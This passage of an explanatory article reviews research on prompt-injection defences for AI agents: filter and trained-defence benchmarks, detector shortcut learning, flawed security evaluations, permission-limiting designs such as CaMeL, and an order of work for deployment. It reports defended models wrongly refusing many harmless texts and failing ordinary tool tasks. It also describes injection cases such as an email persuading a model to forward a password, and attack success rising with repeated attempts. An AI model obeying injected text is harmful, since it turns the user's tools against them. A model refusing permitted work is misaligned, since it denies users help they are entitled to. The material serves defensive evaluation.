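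They also tested five separate filters on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then removed those words.

| Filter | Refused with trigger words | Refused without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words alone therefore account for 1 to 30 points. The paper's headline figure of up to 50 points comes from comparing the trigger prompts with a different set of ordinary prompts, so other differences between the sets may have contributed to it.

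The evidence that defences also react to unfamiliar topics is weaker. Accuracy on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions fell after the defence training, but five of the six averages reported for this test match those from the two-question prompts. The loss may therefore come mostly from the same position effect. With StruQ, Llama 3's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 8 points to 60% on the first question in a prompt, and from 62% to 5% on the second.

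*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, March 2026) tested defended models on 289 attacks, many written to avoid the usual telltale words, and on 61 harmless technical texts that contained such words. Llama 3 with StruQ and Llama 3 with SecAlign missed 63% and 73% of all the attacks, and 73% to 86% of those in the two categories that best avoided the telltale words. They also wrongly refused 71% and 25% of the harmless texts, while the undefended model refused none.

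The undefended model stopped 83% of the attacks, so the training seems to have made things worse. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which counts an attack as stopped only if the model refuses. StruQ trains a model to prioritize the real instructions over anything in the data, which a model could do without refusing. Meta's own version of SecAlign wrongly refused only 0.2% of harmless texts, which suggests that excessive refusal is avoidable. A direct comparison is unsafe, though, because that figure can't come from the same 61 texts, where a single refusal would be 1.6%.

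Li and Zhao also had the models carry out 97 tasks with software tools. Models defended with StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step in 47% to 77% of tasks, before they had read any outside material, compared with about 3% for undefended models. Mistral completed 1% of the tasks with SecAlign and 50.5% without it. But models sometimes recovered from a failed first step. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at that step in 77% of tasks and still completed 80% of them overall, only 6 percentage points fewer than without the defence.

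### Detectors that recognise the dataset

Detectors can also learn where an example came from, as the pneumonia networks learned which hospital had taken an X-ray. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so recognising the dataset was often enough to give the right answer. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time.

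With the usual random split, one detector had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin trained it on all but one dataset and tested it on the remaining one, the combined AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the gap between the two tests was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's weight before and after leaving out each dataset:

retention = smallest value of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

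If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 in the full detector to 0.2 when a collection of office emails is left out, its retention is 0.1, and it probably recognises office emails. By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Adversarial training and reweighting the examples did not close the gap.

Detectors of software flaws rely on shortcuts too. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the risk scores that such detectors gave the same code before and after a programmer fixed it. When the fix made the code more than 15% longer, a detector based on the model CodeBERT rated the flawed version as riskier in only 25.8% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

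The detectors' errors came mainly from the length of the code. In the training data, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions had a known flaw, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth, but 81% of fixes made the code longer. To test this explanation, the researchers took 133 pairs and added unrelated comments, which don't change what a program does, to the flawed version until it was longer than the fixed one. Four detectors ranked 12% to 28% of these pairs correctly before the change and 59% to 91% afterwards. The researchers' own remedy reached only 59.4% on the full test set.

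Bian and colleagues also cite work in which classifiers based only on word frequency came close to the best methods on common datasets. A high score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that a detector uses more than word frequency to find flaws.

### Faulty tests in security research

These are old mistakes in computer security. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 prominent papers for ten common faults and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% gave the model information it would not have in use. More than half had an inadequate threat model.

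One of their experiments measured the effect of this on Android malware detection, where researchers often use data in which the harmless apps come from Google Play and the malicious ones mostly from Chinese app stores. With such a mix, a well-known detector called DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malware. When all the apps came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. The web address of Google's store was among DREBIN's five strongest signs that an app was harmless.

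Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, which hardly revealed the problem. There were ten harmless apps for every malicious one, so a program that labelled everything harmless would have scored 91%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which bypassed ten detectors of altered images, makes a similar criticism of accuracy. Suppose half the test pictures are altered. One detector catches a fifth of them with no false alarms, and another catches all of them but also flags 80% of the ordinary pictures. Both are 60% accurate, but only the first would be usable.

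Language models have added new ways for tests to go wrong, such as using test questions that were already in a model's training data. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 for nine faults and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults. In an experiment, leaking a fifth of the test data into training raised a detector's score by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

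Neither review shows that the papers' conclusions are false. Some faults are hard to avoid, and the reviewers chose what to count. But Arp and colleagues surveyed the researchers they had criticised, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the faults.

### Limiting what the system may do

A different approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. For example, an assistant that summarises emails from strangers should not be able to send money.

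Stricter systems check each action with an ordinary program that doesn't learn from data. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed, works roughly as follows:

1. The system draws up a plan from the user's request alone.
2. A separate model with no access to tools reads the untrusted material.
3. Every piece of data carries a label that records where it came from and who may see it.
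4. Before each action, the program checks the labels and blocks anything the rules forbid.

An email could still persuade the model to forward a password, but the program would refuse to send it.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on one standard test, with no successful injection, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. They warn that researchers have mostly tested such systems on fixed sets of attacks, which also made earlier defences look good. They ran an adaptive test on one system, Progent, with a small model. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one was probably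 not strong, and the researchers themselves call the result a single small data point.

*CapLite* (2026) compares five systems on 15 models. The same researchers developed the first system in the table. The number of tokens per task indicates the running cost.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 0 | 29% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | about 27% | 93,700 |
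| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |

Of 13,935 attempted attacks on CaMeL, 20 succeeded. The three systems that let more attacks through also completed more tasks, and all three used a language model to write some of the security rules or plans. Their security therefore depends partly on the model again, which these systems were supposed to avoid.

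The loss of usefulness arises because some tasks require an assistant to act on text it has read, which the rules forbid. One example is the request "do what my manager's email says". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most cannot support tasks of this kind. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that a better arrangement of a group of agents recovers some of the lost usefulness, up to a limit.

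The results also depend on how developers build the restrictions. In *INFUSE* (2026), simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent did not clearly improve security, and the simplified Progent cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of four models. Meta's trained model was the only added defence with a measurable benefit. These results don't apply to the full systems, but they are a reason to test each installation and keep trained defences as an extra layer.

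Restricting a system's permissions cannot prevent harm from actions the system must be able to take. The recruiter's model has to score CVs, so blocking its access to email would not stop a candidate from raising his own score. If a wrong answer is itself harmful, someone has to check the answers, or the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

### An order of work

Suppose a company wants an assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The evidence suggests doing the work in this order:

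1. **Write the threat model.** Anyone can send the company an email, and the worst result is whatever an attacker could do with the assistant's tools. The company can reduce that risk before it builds a detector, for example by capping refunds and removing tools the assistant doesn't need.
2. **Test the known cues.** Testers should move harmless text to the end of a prompt, add and remove trigger words, and change the topic and length, one at a time. They should also hold out whole datasets, since a random split hides shortcuts that identify the source.
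3. **Run an adaptive test.** Someone who knows the defence should build an attack for it, starting with the simplest one that might work. If giving the attacker more knowledge or more attempts doesn't help, the test itself may be faulty.
4. **Measure the cost to normal use.** The measure should be completed tasks, because small error rates add up. If a detector wrongly blocks 2% of steps, a ten-step task has an 18% chance of at least one interruption.
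5. **Monitor after release.** David C recommends logging what the model reads and writes and which tools it calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed calls may be an early warning.

Monitoring matters because attackers who keep trying are more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A company that notices the first few failed attempts and cuts the attacker off keeps the risk much closer to 4.7%.
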